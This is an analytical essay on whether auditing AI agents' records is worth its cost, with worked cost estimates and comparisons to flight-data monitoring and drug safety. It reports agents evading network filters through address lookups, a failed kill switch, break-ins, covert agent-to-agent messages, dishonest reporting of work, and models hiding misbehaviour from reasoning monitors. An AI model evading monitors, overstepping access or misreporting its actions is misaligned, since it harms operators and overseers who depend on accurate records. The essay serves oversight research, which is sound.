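Before the shop derives limits from its logs, someone should audit a sample of the conversations and remove any abuse they find. Abuse that nobody recognises will remain in the data, so a limit learned from past behaviour needs further review even if it seems to work.

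### Permissions that agents rarely need

Operators who follow least privilege by removing every permission that an agent has not used recently may remove some that it still needs, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Even a long log can miss uses that are rare. Suppose the refund agent may refund orders more than a year old, and the shop needs this only when a manufacturer recalls a product, about once a year on average. The chance that a 90-day log contains no such refund is about 78%. If the shop removed the permission, the agent would turn customers away during the next recall.

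The shop could ask the staff who handle recalls before changing the permission, or keep it and require approval for each use. With approval required, a rare refund would wait for an employee, but the customer could still get the money. Hospitals similarly allow overrides because a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient normally assigned to someone else.

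## Whether discovery justifies auditing without a guarantee

An audit cannot certify that an agent is safe, so the case for auditing rests on what reviewers discover. The case has four premises.

1. Some harmful behaviour gets past the limits already in place.
2. Some of that behaviour leaves records in which a reviewer can recognise it.
3. The behaviour would happen again, and the operator can remedy it once someone has found it.
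4. The harm avoided is worth more than the audit costs.

If all four premises are true, an operator should audit its agents even though the audit certifies nothing. The first is well supported. The next two hold for many failures but not all, and the fourth depends on numbers that differ between operators.

### Harm that gets past limits

OpenAI's experience in September 2026 counts against the possible objection that the known failures came from careless engineering, such as test machines left online, and that well-built limits would leave audits little to find. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions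 and reduced standing privileges.

On September 20, an agent in training still contacted a public chatbot. It got past the network filters by sending its queries through the service that looks up website addresses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The case shows that an agent can get past limits that a company has only just strengthened, but it isn't evidence for audits in particular, because a runtime monitor caught it.

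### Recognising an act and explaining it

Reviewers have found many harmful acts in stored records, but often late. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had not caused real-world harm. OpenAI's agents had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

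A reviewer can also recognise a bad act without knowing why the agent did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not establish that a model knowingly acted against its developer's intent. Researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The reason for the act may not matter much to a company that only wants to stop false refunds. A developer needs to know it, because a model that misunderstood an instruction will behave differently in the next situation from one that knowingly ignored it.

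METR proposes investigating the worst incidents much more deeply. In July 2026, it called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered. These include which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause.

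To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR would also like ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

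METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had much less access. OpenAI set the terms and limited the scope to about one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The AI models that analysed the records for METR were similar to those in the attack, and Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called their analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. The second premise is therefore much safer as a claim about what agents did than as a claim about why they did it.

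### Whether the failure would return

Developers replace their models every few months, and a failure that reviewers find in one version may not occur in the next. If this usually happened, most findings would be out of date before anyone could use them.

There is good evidence that at least some failures recur across model versions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking the user for permission before pushing ahead with tasks. Reviewers had been finding both types of failure in agents for at least a year. OpenAI knew about both problems and still trained a model in which they were worse,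 so finding a failure does not ensure that it gets fixed.

OpenAI gives a more hopeful example. When its long-running model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. OpenAI publishes no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Remedies outside the model are more dependable because they still work after the operator switches models, as a cap on refunds does, whereas retraining has to succeed again each time.

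### What a discovery is worth

Suppose an agent causes 50 harmful events a year, each costing the company $10,000. An audit has a 60% chance of discovering the cause after three months, and the remedy then prevents 80% of the remaining events. The expected saving over the first year is

0.6 × 0.8 × 50 × 0.75 × $10,000 = $180,000,

where 0.75 is the share of the year still to come. The company has to pay for the audit whether or not it discovers anything. If the audit costs $100,000, the expected gain is $80,000. At that price, a successful discovery saves $300,000, so the audit pays for itself as long as the chance of discovery is above one in three.

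The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| None | $180,000 |
| Discovery comes after nine months | $60,000 |
| The remedy prevents only 30% of later events | $67,500 |
| Someone might have noticed without an audit | $120,000 |
| The agent stays in use for three years | $660,000 |

Each month of delay reduces the saving by $20,000. The fourth row is based on an assumed 50% chance that staff or customers would have noticed the problem anyway after six months. The company could then expect to avoid 22 events with an audit and 10 without one, so only 12 are attributable to the audit. Audits are therefore worth most for failures that staff and customers are unlikely to notice.

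The three-year figure assumes that the events would continue at the same rate and that the remedy would keep working. A remedy also has costs. Suppose it wrongly blocks $50,000 of useful work during the rest of the year. The company introduces the remedy only in the 60% of cases where it discovers the problem, so the expected loss is $30,000, and the expected gain from a $100,000 audit falls from $80,000 to $50,000.

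These figures exclude savings by other companies, which may search their own records after a disclosure, as Anthropic did. A company that counts only its own savings will probably audit too little and disclose even less.

The chance of discovery is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody knows how likely reviewers are to recognise a failure type they have never seen, and the published miss rates apply to known types. A company can avoid relying on this number by starting with a small audit. If reviewers find several unfamiliar failures in a few hundred traces, a larger audit is probably worth the money.

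### Harm that happens once

The calculation changes when the harm is a single irreversible event. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, for example by publishing a company's entire customer database. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, as in the earlier example, but once the data are public, there are no later events for a remedy to prevent. An audit afterwards can help other companies and the people affected, but it does not reduce this company's loss.

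An audit can still help if it finds a precursor, such as a near miss in which the agent tried to upload the file and failed. Suppose half of such disasters have a precursor, reviewers recognise 30% of precursors in time, and the fix removes 80% of the risk. The expected saving is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $60,000, a third of the saving from the 50 smaller events. If the audit cost $100,000, the company would lose money on average.

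The average also understates the problem, because a company that could not survive a $50 million loss should be willing to pay more than $500,000 a year to avoid it. It should spend that money first on a limit that makes the upload impossible.

Nobody acted on the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack in July. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents had been leaving one another messages since May. A reviewer who found those messages in May or June could have warned OpenAI that its agents were not isolated. Since the evidence existed for about two months, a review every few weeks might have prevented the attack, but a yearly one probably would not have.

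Some disasters may have no recognisable precursor. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that any list of warning signs will be incomplete in potentially fatal ways. MIRI expects advanced AI to produce outcomes that nobody could have anticipated. It wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its benefits. If an agent could do irreversible harm on its first attempt, MIRI's argument is a strong reason not to deploy it on the promise of later audits, but it doesn't justify skipping audits of agents that companies already use.

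### More actions than anyone can review

As agents do more work, reviewers will be able to read a smaller share of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company is working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Investigating a single incident is also expensive. METR's brief investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits.

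The chance of discovering a type of failure depends on how many runs reviewers read, and hardly at all on what share of the total they read. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a certain failure, a careful review of 3,000 random runs will very probably find it, whether the agent has completed 100,000 runs or 10 million. About 100 runs contain the failure in the first case and about 10,000 in the second, so the same review leads to a remedy for a hundred times as much harm. For failures of this kind, auditing becomes more worthwhile as agents complete more runs.

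This reply does not cover every failure. If the number of bad runs stays the same while the total grows, they become harder to find in a random sample. Misuse spread across accounts is also harder to find in a larger archive, because a small sample is unlikely to contain two runs by the same person. Agents that work for days produce much longer traces, which take more work to read.

Automated review is also expensive. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. The system runs lightweight classifiers on everything the model writes, then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. An after-the-fact audit could cost less because it can sample the activity and does not have to keep up with live runs. Even a few percent might be too much for an agent that saves a company only slightly more than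 it costs to run.

### A clean report as reassurance

Outside AI, critics of auditing have long argued that it mainly provides reassurance. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this case in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes many audits as "rituals of verification". He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that their reports can reassure the public without much evidence that anything has improved.

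For AI agents, false confidence could cancel most of the benefit. In the example with 50 events a year, the audit has a 40% chance of missing the problem. If the company then takes the clean report as proof of safety and loosens its limits, harmful events might double for the remaining nine months. That would add 37.5 events, or $375,000 of harm. Multiplied by 40%, the expected cost is $150,000, which reduces the saving from $180,000 to $30,000 before subtracting the cost of the audit.

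The company can avoid this loss if it does not treat a clean report as a reason to loosen restrictions on the agent. A pass mark at the end of an audit makes companies more likely to loosen them. The report should give the number of runs reviewed, the estimated miss rate, and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. Managers under pressure to ship a product may ignore these details, so it helps if the report also lists what the reviewers could not examine.

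False confidence is a bigger danger when the reviewer depends on the company. Anthropic has named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside reviewer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that an open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The AI companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish.

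A harmful act found in a trace is evidence regardless of who paid the reviewer. A conflict of interest mainly weakens clean reports, because a reader cannot tell whether the reviewer looked hard enough or left something out. Clean reports also go out of date. Regular assessments partly address this, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as much more promising than a single assessment when a model is released.

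### Records that the agent can shape

An agent that can plan and carry out a serious attack may also be able to hide it, so audits would catch clumsy agents but miss the most dangerous ones. Training could make this worse. If a developer penalises all the misbehaviour that reviewers find in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing about it but keep doing it.

OpenAI's training proposals address both dangers in part. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for transcripts, which would prevent later changes. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training does not teach the model to write reassuring thoughts. But only two of the approaches to auditing agents that Nian and colleagues surveyed kept records in which an auditor could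 detect tampering.

Write-once storage preserves what the agent wrote even if it is misleading, so an auditor still needs records from systems that the agent does not control. Those records would exist even if the agent wrote nothing about its plans. An agent that can alter those systems too would defeat the audit, so the operator needs to restrict such an agent's access before it runs.

This objection is the most likely to become stronger over time, because audits now depend heavily on models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If this measure falls, a company should give its audits less weight and rely more on containment.

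### Other uses for the money

Money spent on audits could pay for tighter limits instead. Suppose the company in the example reduces its agent's permissions across the board, which prevents 30% of the 50 harmful events. That saves $150,000 a year, compared with an expected gain of $80,000 from the audit after its cost. Reducing permissions is the better choice if it costs less than $70,000 in lost work. A loss that small is quite plausible for an agent whose extra permissions are rarely useful.

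Testing before release is a stronger alternative to auditing, because tests can also discover unforeseen failures, and they do so before any customer is harmed. The remedy can then work for the whole year, so a test with a 45% chance of finding the problem is as useful as an audit with a 60% chance. If both cost the same and are equally likely to find the problem, testing before release is better.

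Tests miss failures that depend on real users and long periods of use. Although OpenAI tests its models extensively, it says its long-running model failed in ways its existing tests had not covered. One remedy is to make tests more like real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it. The method helped expose a form of misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", and models were less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

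Such tests need records of real use, as audits do. A company must store conversations to replay them, and must review them to know which ones to replay. METR has also argued since January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous while only their developers are using them.

A company should therefore spend the first part of its safety budget on cheap limits and tests for harms it can already describe. Further spending on them becomes less useful, because the remaining harms are the ones nobody has thought of. At that point, an audit is likely to be worth more than another test of the same kind.

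### Proofs and safety cases

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than audits or tests can provide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

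For a harm that can happen only once, such a guarantee would be far more valuable than an audit, because it would apply before the agent acted. But a proof covers only what the world model and the specification contain. A refund agent could provably respect its cap and still invent damage reports if the specification left them out, and an audit is one way to discover that omission.

Safety cases are a less demanding alternative. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes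 they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases.

卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the proposal would work. One team member writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all affected training.

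Audit findings are useful in this process because one trace of an agent leaving its sandbox is enough to refute a safety case that relies on the sandbox, although thousands of clean traces support the case only a little. The proposal has two important weaknesses. It covers reinforcement learning but not the later use of models, where many of the known failures occurred, and it would give the vetoes to OpenAI's own leaders.

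### Flight data and drug side effects

Aviation and medicine both examine records after the fact without expecting them to prove safety. Airlines collect data from ordinary flights and search them for precursors of accidents, such as landing approaches that were too fast or too steep. This practice, called flight-data monitoring, lets an airline retrain its pilots or ask for a change to a flight path before anyone crashes.

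According to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, along with new aircraft, regulations and other changes. The team relied mostly on accident investigations at first and added data from routine flights later, so the decline is evidence for learning from records in general but only weak evidence for flight-data monitoring. Aircraft are also easier to study than AI agents, because the laws of flight do not change and pilots cannot rewrite the flight recorder.

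Medicine offers a more direct measure of what review after release can find. Regulators approve a drug after trials that typically involve hundreds or thousands of patients, too few to reveal rare side effects. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm once the drug is in general use. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the agency later withdrew the product (in three cases), added its most serious kind of warning or issued a safety communication.

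Those trials were far more standardised than most tests of AI agents, yet regulators still learned something important about almost a third of the products afterwards. In most cases, they responded with a warning that let patients keep using the drug, much as an operator might add an approval step. The study does not show how many patients the warnings protected. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. An AI model may be out of use long before then, so reviewers of agents need to work much faster than drug regulators.

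### Legal duties to keep and review records

Current law does more to preserve records than to make anyone review them. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and providers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties will start in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others. The Act does not generally require an independent auditor to read the logs, and an ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. In the United States, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. There is no general federal duty to report incidents.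 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants one, told The Indian Express that not being able to rely on mandatory reports is "a big problem". The external audits that leading AI companies accepted in a White House accord in September are voluntary. The EU's six-month minimum may also be too short for audits that aim at discovery, since Anthropic's fourth incident was about seven months old when the company found it.
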